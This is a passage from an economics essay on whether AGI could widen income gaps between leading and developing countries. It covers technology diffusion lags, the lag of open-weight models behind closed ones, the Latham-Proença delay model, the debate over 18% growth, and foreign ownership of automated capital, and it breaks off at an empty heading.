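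Suppose workers in the leader earn $30 an hour and make 100 units an hour with a method they know well. Someone then invents a method that yields 50 units an hour at first and 200 after enough practice. Each unit costs the leader 30 cents with the old method and would cost 60 cents with the new one, so its firms ignore the invention. In the follower, where workers earn $10 an hour, a unit made with the new method costs 20 cents. Firms there adopt it and, with practice, reach 200 units an hour. The follower is then twice as productive as the old leader and pays twice the wages.

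The follower enters the market as long as

starting productivity of the new method ÷ productivity of the old one > follower's wage ÷ leader's wage

The comparison here is 0.5 against 0.33. The leader's firms have good reason not to switch early, because a firm that did would bear the losses itself, while every firm in the country would share what it learned. A government could solve this by subsidising the switch.

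Brezis and colleagues give four conditions for overtaking:

- The difference in wages must be large.
- Experienced producers must find the new technology worse than the old one at first.
- Experience with the old technology must be of little use with the new one.
- The new technology must end up much better.

"Leapfrogging in International Competition" (1993) uses the Dutch as its historical example. They were rich from shipping, banking and trade, and left cotton spinning to the poorer English. The paper also raised the possibility that Japan was overtaking the United States. Japan did not, which suggests that the conditions for overtaking are easier to recognise afterwards.

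### Could a low-wage country overtake an AGI leader?

High wages encourage the adoption of AGI rather than discouraging it, so today's rich countries are less likely to neglect it while a poorer one takes it up. AGI replaces workers instead of giving them a new method to practise, so a machine that does an hour's work for $12 is worth using where workers earn $30 an hour but not where they earn $10. The third condition also fails, since experience with today's chips, data centres and AI models should be very useful for building AGI.

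Overtaking might be likelier later, if someone found a very different and eventually better way to build AI or robots after one country already had AGI. The fourth condition would then hold. But low wages would matter less and less. Suppose the follower's wages are a third of the leader's and machines cost the same in both countries. How good the new method has to be at the start depends on labour's share of the leader's costs:

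| Labour's share of costs | Starting productivity the follower needs, relative to the old method |
|---|---|
| 100% | 33% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 20% | 87% |
| 0% | 100% |

In the last row, the follower adopts the new method only if it is at least as good as the old one from the first day, and in that case the leader adopts it too. So under full automation, cheap labour no longer gives the follower a way to overtake the leader.

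The follower's advantage could instead come from lower costs other than wages. Brezis and colleagues suggest that high rents and congestion can hold back a leading region in the same way as high wages. If electricity were 30% of the cost of running an AI economy and the follower paid half as much for it, a new method could be profitable there while it was still up to 15% less productive than the established one. This is a much smaller advantage than a threefold wage gap gives today, and the leader's companies could also benefit from it by building in the follower country.

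The leader's firms would also be less likely to ignore a promising method than the firms in the model, which ignore it because each keeps so little of what it learns to itself. A large AI company keeps much more, so it has a reason to accept a few years of losses. It could also try a new method on a small share of its machines. Politics might still hold a leader back if voters or established industries blocked new power lines, factories or robots that a follower allowed.

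A follower may have a better chance of overtaking the leader through size. In both Young's model and Grossman and Helpman's, a follower with a much larger workforce can do so if the leader's head start is small. Once machines do the work, the size of the workforce depends on how many machines a country can build and power. A follower that was only slightly behind in AI, but could add chips, robots and power stations much faster, might overtake the leader even if no knowledge spread between the two countries.

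## How fast technologies have spread, and how fast AI is spreading

The catch-up examples so far have mostly used a copying speed of 5% a year. Records of how railways, tractors and computers spread around the world give a better idea of the real figure. They also show that a technology can reach a country quickly and still do little for its income.

### When a technology arrives and how much people use it

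In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, including transport, steel, electricity and computing. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Their 2008 draft, which put the average at 47 years, attributed 54% of the variation in adoption delays to differences between technologies and 18% to differences between countries. How soon a country adopts AI may therefore depend more on the kind of technology AI is than on the country. In Comin and Hobijn's model, late adoption accounts for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

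These lags start at the date of invention, so even the inventing country has one. The delay D in the earlier formulas is the follower's lag minus the leader's.

A country with few telephones may have received them late, or it may have had them for decades and made little use of them. To tell the two apart, Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, looked at the shape of each country's curve. Leaving out adjustments for income, their equation is roughly

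log of use = height + trend × year + k × ln(years since arrival)

The trend and k are the same in every country. Late arrival moves the curve to the right, and less intensive use moves it down. The last term adds k ÷ (years since arrival) to the growth rate. If k is 1, which is close to the estimate for technologies counted in machines, the term adds 20 percentage points a year when telephones arrived five years ago and 2.5 points when they arrived forty years ago. So if two countries have equally few telephones, the one with fast but slowing growth got them late, and the one with slow, steady growth uses them less.

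The method requires records from the early years, because every country's curve is nearly straight after that. Comin and Mestieri had data on 1,841 country-technology pairs, and about 65% gave usable estimates. When they let the shape of the curve differ between countries, they rejected the common shape in only 6% of cases.

### Faster arrival, less intensive use

Comin and Mestieri studied 25 technologies and 139 countries, comparing 17 rich "Western" countries, including Japan, with the rest. Their trend lines imply that a technology invented in 1820 reached the other countries 42.5 years after the Western ones. For a technology invented in 1983, the year they give for the internet, the delay was between three and four years. In the middle version of the catch-up equation, a delay of 1/c years corresponds to a catch-up speed of c, so c would have risen from 2.4% to nearly 30%.

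Intensity of use moved the other way. The trend puts the other countries at 55% of the Western level for a technology from 1820, and at 24% for one from 1983. This is a loose fit that explains only 11% of the variation, and the individual technologies are more interesting than the line:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years | Average intensity (Western countries = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
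| Mule spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83% |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75% |
| Telephones | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

The averages include the Western countries themselves, so the true gap between the two groups is wider. The gaps are largest for machines from around 1900 and smaller for computers and the internet, so "ever wider" describes the nineteenth century's inventions better than the twentieth's.

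*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 update by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo from the World Intellectual Property Organization, added mobile networks and clean energy. 4G took two years on average to arrive, and its estimated intensity in developing countries was 135% of the advanced level. However, the 4G data count everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone, so they don't show how many people used it. The figures for wind and solar count electricity generated. The average country in the sample used wind at 99% of the intensity of advanced economies and solar at 81%, though only 32 and 35 countries, respectively, had good enough data. Expensive equipment can therefore spread fairly evenly, though solar power took 56 years from its invention to do so.

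Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the use of a typical technology varied about five times as much between countries as income did, and that mostly the same countries led in every technology. But the gap within each technology shrank by about 4% a year, a rate that would halve it in 17 years. A follower can be catching up in every existing technology and still stay far behind, because new technologies keep opening more gaps.

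### What this did to incomes

Comin and Mestieri put their two trends into a growth model in which the technological frontier speeds up in 1765, from 0.2% growth a year to 2%. In the model, the income gap between Western and other countries grows by a factor of 2.95 between 1820 and 2000. In the historical figures it grew by a factor of 3.9, so the model reproduces about three-quarters of the increase. They also ran it with one or both trends switched off:

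| What changes over time | Growth of the income gap, 1820–2000 |
|---|---|
| Lags shrink and intensity diverges | 2.95-fold |
| Neither changes | 2.1-fold |
| Only the lags shrink | almost none |
| Only intensity diverges | 3.5-fold |

In the second row, poorer countries fall behind only because the frontier speeds up while their delay in adopting new technologies stays the same. In the third row, they keep using new technologies as intensively, relative to rich countries, as they did before industrialisation, and the faster arrival of those technologies returns them by 2000 to roughly their relative position in 1820. Adoption delays account for about half of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and intensity of use explains why it continued in the twentieth.

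The estimates of lags and intensity take account of each country's income over time, but they don't guarantee that the model will reproduce the historical growth of incomes, so the close match is some evidence in its favour. The match doesn't explain why use diverged, and Comin and Mestieri don't claim to know. Low intensity could come from taxes, missing roads, scarce credit or powerful groups that block a technology. Poverty could also be partly responsible. Comin and Mestieri assume that demand for technology rises in proportion to income, and the divergence remains when they let demand rise faster. But a country with bad courts and unreliable electricity would use almost everything less, and this would appear in the model as a technology gap.

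### Britain's industrial lead

Britain tried hard to keep its early lead. From the early eighteenth century, it punished people who recruited skilled British workers for jobs abroad, and in the 1770s and 1780s it banned exports of textile machinery. Parliament let craftsmen emigrate freely from 1824 and dropped the last limits on machinery exports in 1843.

Technology got out of Britain despite the bans. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs, left for the United States in 1789, and had a mill running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. The United States passed Britain in steel output in the 1880s, and Germany did in the 1890s. By most estimates, American income per person overtook Britain's around the start of the twentieth century. Britain therefore kept its lead over the rivals best placed to end it for somewhat more than a century.

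Other countries waited much longer for the same machines. In Comin and Mestieri's data, the quickest tenth of countries had mule spindles within 58 years of their invention, but the median country took 167 years. For steam and motor ships, the figures are 21 and 107 years. The quickest spindle adopters had them by the late 1830s, just before the export ban ended. This timing is weak evidence that the ban worked, because war had disrupted Europe for much of the period and few countries had the coal, capital and customers to run a mill.

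Countries that started late could still catch up. Comin and Hobijn found that Japan's rise from the late nineteenth century and that of the East Asian "tigers" after 1950 both coincided with large falls in adoption lags. Mali, by contrast, is further behind Britain in income than it was in 1800.

### How far behind the best downloadable models are

AI spreads with several lags, and people often quote the shortest as if it were the only one. The capability lag is the time other developers take to match the best model. The access lag is the time before people in a country can use AI at all. The productive-use lag is the time before the country's firms use AI widely enough to raise output.

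Estimates of the capability lag usually compare closed models, which customers can reach only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag on a given day as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out a month earlier, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

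Open models used to lag further behind closed ones. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up*, they caught up with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, well over a year after its release. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026, slightly more than its earlier estimate of three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. At the rate closed models were improving, this means they could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could.

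Some tests show a bigger gap. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in computer security. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train models on public questions, on purpose or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. All these comparisons leave out models that companies keep to themselves. A leader that uses its best model internally for months before selling it has a longer lead than these figures show.

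### Chip controls, and technology flowing to the leader

The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, much as Britain once banned exports of machinery. It is hard to tell how much these limits have slowed Chinese developers. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's index, against GPT-5's 150. Epoch calls its GPT-5 computing figure speculative, but even if it were off by a factor of three, Moonshot would have nearly matched GPT-5's score with less than a third of the computing.

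So Chinese models have stayed only months behind despite the controls. The controls may still have had an effect, since with unlimited chips the lag might have been shorter or disappeared. Later developers also need less computing to reach a given score, because methods improve and they can train on the answers of existing models. A chip shortage could hold back the use of AI more than its development. A company trains a model once but needs more chips as it adds customers, so a country could have an excellent model and too little computing to run it across its economy.

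Technology also flows towards the leader. The best American open-weight model on Raschka's list, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further back than Kimi. An American firm that wants a model it can download and modify therefore has good reason to choose a Chinese one, and a US House report in November 2026 described American companies doing so. The usual economic models of catch-up assume that ideas flow only from leader to follower. If the leader's firms can build on the follower's work for free, the leader also gains something from the follower's progress and may keep its lead longer than those models predict.

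### Who has access to AI, and who uses it

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Who on Earth Is Using GenAI*, found that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, reached almost every economy within 16 months of ChatGPT's release. Middle-income countries accounted for more than half of generative AI traffic, while low-income countries, which have several hundred million people, accounted for less than 1%. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people still lack the basics that AI requires, such as electricity and an internet connection. In countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little digital text for models to learn from, adoption was also lower than income and internet access would predict.

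The most regular figures on use also come from Microsoft, which estimates the share of working-age people who used a generative AI product in a given period. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) gives the figures for both halves of 2025, and Digital Watch's *Worldwide AI adoption surges, new report shows* gives those for early 2026:

| Period | Global North | Global South | Difference in points | Ratio |
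|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |

The gap in AI use between the North and the South is widening in percentage points, as news reports often say, but the ratio has barely changed. RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site, reports that the gap widened again in the second quarter, when use in the North reached 28.8%. Measured in years, the South's lag in use is already much longer than the lag in capability. If the South keeps adding users at its recent pace, it will reach the North's early-2025 level around the end of 2028, more than three and a half years later. This is a rough estimate, because the pace may well pick up.

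The countries that build the best AI models are not the heaviest users of AI. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports Microsoft's estimates of AI adoption, which are 26.3% for the United States, 15.4% for China and 59.4% for the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the Emirates at 70.1% by March 2026. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It* (August 2026), Rebecca Patterson argues that it is premature to assume the United States will gain the most economically from AI.

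These numbers call for some caution. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that Microsoft starts with activity on Windows computers and adjusts for how many people own a computer and how much they use phones instead. The adjustment matters most in poor countries, where computers are scarce. The measure also counts someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe the same as an engineer who uses AI all day.

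### Why productive use can trail by years

There is much less evidence on productive use. Coefficient Giving cites International Monetary Fund (IMF) research, also based on activity on Windows devices, that found poor countries lag behind in using language models. Even in rich countries, many firms have yet to start using AI. *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found AI use to be over twice as common among large firms as among firms in general.

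A firm in Zambia can download the same model as a firm in California within hours. To get much output from it, the Zambian firm also needs reliable power, good data, and managers who can reorganise the work. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists similar obstacles. It recommends that poorer countries adapt cheap, specialised AI to local needs instead of trying to build frontier models.

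Low wages also make automation less worthwhile. In Coefficient Giving's example, a robot that costs $50,000 a year replaces a worker who costs $65,000 in Seattle but only $2,000 in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi. An employer in Lilongwe has no reason to buy the robot, even if it is on sale there from the first day. In a model from *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), AI could raise growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income ones, and better access and preparation would probably not close the whole gap.

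Productive use matters most for income. Suppose the frontier grows at 18% a year, one of the AGI growth rates used earlier. A country that trails the leader by four months in everything is only about 6% poorer. In Comin and Mestieri's model, a country that gets every technology on the same day as the leader but uses each one half as intensively is 63% poorer. A delay would lower income by the same amount if it lasted 50 years with the frontier growing at 2%, or five and a half years with it growing at 18%.

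## What a fixed delay costs when the leader speeds up

A ten-year delay leaves a follower 18% poorer than a leader that grows at 2% a year, but 83% poorer than one that grows at 18%. Coefficient Giving compares this to a bicycle race. A rider who is 30 seconds behind at 10 metres a second trails by 300 metres. When both riders go downhill at 20 metres a second, the same 30-second delay becomes a 600-metre gap.

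In August 2026, Latham-Proença published a model of why the delay might stay the same while growth speeds up, and how much developing countries would lose as a result.

### Why poorer countries would automate later

In the model, firms automate a task as soon as machines can do it more cheaply than people. Machine costs fall at the same rate everywhere, but a poorer country has cheaper labour and more expensive machines, so firms there automate each task later.

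Suppose machine costs halve every three years. In the leader, a person does a task for $10 and a machine does it for $40. The machine has to become four times cheaper, which takes two halvings, or six years. In the follower, a person does the task for $2. A machine does it for $80, because loans are expensive, the power supply is unreliable and few engineers can maintain it. The machine has to become 40 times cheaper, which takes about 16 years, so the follower automates the task about ten years after the leader.

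A harder task might cost $160 by machine in the leader and $320 in the follower, with the same labour costs. The leader automates it after 12 years and the follower after 22. The delay is again ten years, because the difficulty of the task cancels out:

D = h × log₂[(M_F/W_F) ÷ (M_L/W_L)]

Here M is the cost of doing the task by machine, W is the cost of having a person do it, and h is the time machine costs take to halve. In the example, the follower's ratio of machine cost to labour cost is ten times the leader's, so it automates 3 × log₂(10), or about ten, years later. If its ratio were only five times the leader's, it would automate three years sooner.

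W is the cost of a unit of work, which varies less between countries than wages do. In Latham-Proença's example, an accountant in Malawi earns perhaps a thirtieth of what one in Seattle earns, but also completes fewer accounts in a year.

Latham-Proença's central value for the delay D is ten years. Slow adopters of recent digital technologies have trailed fast ones by six to eight years, and the estimate adds a few more years for less intensive use. A tenfold cost disadvantage and a three-year halving time also give ten years, but nobody has measured the tenfold disadvantage, so this calculation is only a plausibility check, not separate evidence. Latham-Proença also takes delays of 15 or 20 years seriously.

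The formula leaves out one reason for delay. AI is better at office work than at physical work, and poor countries do relatively little office work. The first wave of automation would therefore speed up less of the work in Mali than in the United States, even if machines cost the same in both.

### How the gap opens

In the central case, the leader's transition takes 15 years. Machines take over the remaining human tasks slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when only the hardest are left. The leader's growth rises from 2% to 18% along the way, according to

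growth + 5% = 7% × (23/7)^u

where u is the share of those tasks that machines have taken over and 5% is the rate at which capital wears out. Growth is 7.7% when u is a half and 12.1% when it is three-quarters. Latham-Proença chose this curve as a simple way to join the two end points, and the theory does not require that exact shape.

The follower gets the same boost to growth D years later. The gap here is between a developing country with the delay and the same country without it. At any moment, the log gap between these two paths is the boost that the path without the delay has received over the last D years. After the transition, the boost is constant at B, the total rise in the growth rate, so the log gap settles at B × D and

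income without the delay ÷ income with it = exp(B × D)

With B at 16 percentage points and D at ten years, this is exp(1.6), or 4.95. The country's ordinary growth, which Latham-Proença sets at 2.5%, is the same on both paths and cancels out. Here is how the gap develops:

| Years since the leader's transition began | Growth without the delay | Growth with the delay | Income ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
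| 5 | 4.9% | 2.5% | 1.04 |
| 10 | 12.7% | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| 15 | 18.5% | 4.9% | 2.7 |
| 20 | 18.5% | 12.7% | 4.4 |
| 25 | 18.5% | 18.5% | 4.95 |

The gap stops widening after 25 years, which is the length of the transition plus the delay. Coefficient Giving calls this period the detachment window. Income per person starts at $4,200, the average for low- and middle-income countries excluding China. The model counts China as part of the frontier. By year 25, income per person is about $108,000 without the delay and $22,000 with it. The delayed country's income is then more than five times its starting level, but about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay.

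The ratio of the leader's income to the follower's changes by a slightly different amount, because the leader's ordinary growth is 2%, half a point less than the follower's. The ratio rises 4.4-fold over the 25 years. Britain's lead over Mali has grown about as much since 1800, a period nine times as long.

Coefficient Giving estimates the present value of the lost income at about $1.2 quadrillion for the 5.4 billion people in these countries. Putting AI to productive use one year sooner would be worth $42.6 trillion, more than a third of current annual world output.

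These totals depend heavily on B and D. The next table gives the final income ratio for other values:

| Leader's final growth rate | D = 2 years | D = 5 | D = 10 | D = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% (machines take over all the tasks) | 1.4 | 2.2 | 4.95 | 25 |
| 12.1% (three-quarters of them) | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 7.7% (half of them) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 |

A very fast transition is hard to reconcile with a long delay, because falling machine costs drive both. If costs halved every 18 months instead of every three years, the transition would take seven and a half years and the delay would last five, so the final ratio would be 2.2. In this model, faster technical progress makes the gap open sooner but leaves it smaller, as long as the final growth rate is the same.

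### Where the 18% comes from

The 18% is from Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, who simulated an economy under several assumptions about automation. When machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows at about 2%. When machines can do everything within 20 years, or within five, growth eventually settles at 18%. The long-run rate comes from

growth = (A − ρ − δ) ÷ η

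where A is the yearly output of a unit of machine capital, ρ is people's impatience to consume, δ is depreciation, and η measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to a low level now and a high one later. Korinek and Suh use 0.5, 4%, 10% and 2, so growth is (0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10) ÷ 2, or 18%.

They describe these values as standard, but nobody has data on a fully automated economy. Latham-Proença says there is no credible estimate of A for a capital stock made up of robots, data centres, mines and power stations. People in the simulation also invest 56% of what they produce. With the 25% investment rate and 5% depreciation used in the earlier full-automation example, growth would be 7.5%, and a ten-year delay would open a gap of 1.7 instead of 4.95.

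Korinek and Suh also consider an economy that needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals. Capital then stops growing once adding more is no longer worthwhile, and the boom ends. Trammell and Korinek get fast growth even with a fixed supply of land, but only if technology keeps improving. Growth could also exceed 18% if AI sped up research enough. The 18% therefore follows from one set of assumptions about full automation, and Latham-Proença does not use it as a forecast.

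### The dispute over frontier growth

The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, though they stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that this is not a forecast. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving very fast and agree that textbook theory allows an explosion in growth, but they question whether the real economy meets the theory's conditions.

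One recommendation is to ask how rich a country will be before asking how fast it will grow. A country needs to grow only 4.7% a year to become twice as rich in 15 years. At 16.6% a year, it would be ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

Moll and Imas list five conditions for double-digit growth:

- Automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy.
- People have to keep spending heavily on the things that machines make.
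- Firms have to invest, and someone has to buy the output.
- AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy too much value.
- AI has to automate research and make technology improve explosively.

The condition on spending may be the hardest to meet. Suppose machine-made goods account for 60% of spending and their output grows at 20% a year, while everything else grows at 1%. Total growth is then about 12%. If machine-made goods become so cheap that they account for only 10% of spending, total growth falls to about 3%, even though the machines are improving as fast as before.

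The condition on research is more doubtful. Korinek and Suh get 18% growth after full automation, even with no improvement in technology, because machines build more machines. Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and Andrew Ho stake $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen that American GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, will not rise by 15% or more within a year by the end of 2033. Growth counts only if it takes GDP per person above its previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not win the bet. At these odds, either side breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%.

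At 4.5% growth, B is 2.5 points and a ten-year delay opens a gap of exp(0.25), or about 1.3. A developing country would be 22% poorer than if it had adopted AI at once. In *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI* (published as Proenca, 2026), Latham-Proença replied to Moll and Imas that catch-up would be enormously important even at 4–5% growth. That seems right, since a 22% loss of income for billions of people is very large. But it is much less than the 80% in the central case, and too small to call a new divergence on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

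The two sides' short-run forecasts are closer than their headline numbers. In Latham-Proença's central case, the leader's growth averages 5.4% over the first ten years of the transition and passes 15% only around the twelfth year. Even if the transition had begun in 2026, MacAskill's side would lose the bet. A decade of growth at about 5% would therefore be little evidence about whether growth would later reach 18%, and Moll and Imas deliberately make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

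Other models widen the range further. Korinek and colleagues give three scenarios for the United States. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and growth reaches 15%. If those rates lasted, a ten-year delay would open a gap of at most 1.05 in the modest scenario and 3.7 in the extreme one. In Epoch AI's model, growth can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, which is more than four times the 5% that Latham-Proença's curve gives at the same level of automation.

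### Objections about the delay

AI might shorten the delay itself. Coefficient Giving offers the example of a Nigerian chemical plant that struggles because it lacks chemical engineers, a problem AI might solve. Coefficient Giving considers this a reason for hope, but not enough to overcome scarce capital, low wages and poor infrastructure. In the formula, AI advice that halved a tenfold cost disadvantage would cut the delay from ten years to seven and the final gap from 4.95 to about 3.

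Some evidence points to faster adoption. IANS's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies by accelerating growth* (2026) reports the World Bank's view that AI is spreading faster than electricity or the internet did. The Bank estimates that AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing countries, close to the 18.7% in rich ones. But these figures are about cheap tools that help people work. Generative AI might replace 4.5% of jobs in developing countries and 14.2% in rich ones, which fits Latham-Proença's view that the first wave of automation will benefit rich economies more.

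The delay might also shrink because the rewards for adopting AI would be so large. Nelson and Phelps made this point about technology in general. In their catch-up equation, with a catch-up speed of 10%, raising the leader's growth from 2% to 18% widens the technology gap 2.3-fold, compared with 4.95-fold under a fixed delay. Latham-Proença accepts that historical delays come from technologies with ordinary payoffs, but doubts that higher payoffs help much where the obstacle is a shortage of electricity, skills or dollars. If factories in rich countries are bidding for the same robots, poor countries may have to wait no matter how much they want them.

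Regulation could narrow the gap by slowing the leaders, if rich countries restricted AI and poorer ones did not. Coefficient Giving expects competition between the United States, China and Europe to prevent this. It adds that if rich democracies held back, the Gulf states or Russia would be better placed to benefit than the poorest countries.

The model does not include trade. A booming leader would buy more from abroad, and its own goods would get cheaper. In the two-good formula with σ = 4, a 4.95-fold widening in relative output becomes a 3.3-fold widening in relative income. Coefficient Giving expects higher demand mainly for minerals, energy and tourism, and sees no reason why Ethiopia's garment industry, for example, would do better against automated factories than it does now.

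Trade also affects how long the delay lasts. Exports earn the dollars that pay for imported machines, and they bring local firms into contact with demanding customers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Six takes on AI and global development*, agrees that catching up would mostly mean acquiring machines, and expects AI to end the export of services such as call centres. A country that loses its main exports to automation would find it harder to buy the machines it needs, so its delay would grow. The effect would vary a lot between countries, since a copper exporter, for example, might have more dollars than ever.

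Coefficient Giving also concedes that its argument matters much less if robots don't learn to do most physical work. Poor countries with many young workers could then specialise in physical goods that rich countries still need people to make.

Rasmus Andersen, who wrote the *AGI Growth Atlas*, raised the most serious objection in his comments on a draft of Coefficient Giving's essay. In the model, every country eventually completes the same path. Andersen points out that many countries never did so with earlier technologies, and that much of the world still lacks reliable electricity. Most of the countries that did catch up began by exporting manufactured goods made with low-wage labor, then reinvested what they earned. AGI could close that route by automating the low-wage work.

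Latham-Proença agrees that the model is probably too optimistic here, and suggests giving poor countries a lower limit on automation. Suppose machines take over all the tasks in the leader but only three-quarters of them in the follower. The leader's growth settles at 18%, while the follower's growth rises by about 10 percentage points instead of 16. The cost of incomplete adoption then grows by 5.9% a year for as long as those rates last, doubling about every twelve years. A fixed delay doesn't have this effect, so for a country that stops automating partway, the length of D soon matters less than the reason it stopped.

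### Four futures after the transition

What happens after year 25 depends on whether the boom continues and what drives it. Coefficient Giving describes four possibilities.

If every country keeps growing at 18%, the gap stays at 4.95. The leader no longer grows faster than the others, but it keeps its larger lead in level.

If the leader's boost fades, the leader slows down and the follower closes the gap. Suppose the boost ends abruptly in year 25. The follower, ten years behind, keeps getting its own boost until year 35, by which time it has had everything the leader had.

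If the boost instead keeps growing, so does the gap. With a ten-year delay, a boost that rises by one percentage point a year adds 0.10 to the gap in log income every year, so the income ratio grows by about 10.5% a year. Coefficient Giving doesn't try to estimate the value of this scenario, because early leaders might use their advantage to gain permanent power, or everyone might become so rich that the gap stopped mattering.

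Finally, followers might grow faster than the leader after the transition, which would close the gap while growth stayed high everywhere. Coefficient Giving considers this the best outcome but warns against counting on it. Catching up this way requires growth to come mainly from ideas that followers can copy for free, not from machines. Even then, a follower that outgrew the leader by three percentage points a year would need 53 years to reverse a 4.95-fold widening of the gap.

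## Where capital moves and who owns the output

A follower that can't afford the leader's machines may still get them if foreign investors build them there. The follower's output would rise, but much of the income would go to the investors. Investors might also take savings out of the follower to build machines in the leader, where returns have gone up.

### Where investors would build

Suppose an investor has $100 million for a factory. The follower country has cheaper workers, land and electricity, but a factory there would lose a fifth of its output to power cuts and port delays.

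| Each year | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $60m | $48m |
| Wages | $30m | $8m |
| Land and electricity | $15m | $9m |
| Return today | 15% | 31% |
| Return if machines do all the work at no extra cost | 45% | 39% |

Today the investor builds the factory in the follower country, mainly to save $22 million on wages. Full automation removes that saving, and the follower's cheap land and electricity don't make up for its power cuts, so the investor builds in the leading country instead. The follower could attract the factory again by fixing its grid and ports, which would raise the return there to 51%.

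Small differences like these matter more under full automation. As long as production needs workers, each new factory bids up local wages, so returns fall and investors look elsewhere. If output is proportional to capital, returns don't fall as factories multiply, and investors who can build anywhere would put every new machine in the country where it earns even slightly more. In practice, the country with the highest returns would run short of sites, power lines and planning permission, so some investment would move abroad.

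Coefficient Giving expects capital to flow "uphill", from poorer countries to richer ones, while the leader's growth is speeding up. The leader already needs a lot of capital. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) estimates that data centres could need investment worth 3.6% of GDP every year through 2032, increasingly financed by debt. An IMF analysis republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, finds that poorer countries with strong digital sectors, such as China and India, attract steadier foreign investment in AI-related production. Others depend more on short-term money that comes and goes with global credit conditions.

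### One factory in two countries' accounts

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces inside its borders, including output from foreign-owned machines. Gross national income (GNI) measures what the country's residents receive, including profits from machines they own abroad.

Suppose a company from the leader spends $5 billion on an automated factory in the follower. The factory adds $1 billion a year to the follower's output. Local workers, landowners and power suppliers get $150 million of this, and the company gets $850 million as profit. The first row of the table shows this case, and the other rows show the same factory under different arrangements.

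| Arrangement | Follower's GDP | Follower's GNI | Leader's GNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader's company owns it | +$1,000m | +$150m | +$850m |
| The same, with a 20% tax on profits in the follower | +$1,000m | +$320m | +$680m |
| A local firm owns it and borrows the $5 billion from the leader at 10% | +$1,000m | +$500m | +$500m |
| A local firm owns it and has no debt | +$1,000m | +$1,000m | $0 |

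The leader's GDP doesn't change in any row, because the factory is abroad. In the third row, the follower's gain depends on the interest rate, and at 17% the lenders would take all the profit.

Ownership matters much more when machines do most of the work. Suppose both countries have the same GDP, the leader's investors own 80% of the follower's capital, and the follower's residents own nothing in the leader. Then

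follower's GNI = GDP × (1 − capital's share of income × 0.8 × (1 − tax rate on foreign profits))

| Capital's share of income | Leader's GNI ÷ follower's, no tax | With a 30% tax |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 6.1 | 3.0 |
| 100% | 9.0 | 3.5 |

When capital's share of income is a third, as in the textbook economy, foreign ownership on this scale reduces the follower's income by about a quarter. Under full automation, the reduction is four-fifths, even though half of all production still takes place in the follower.

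### When robots replace workers

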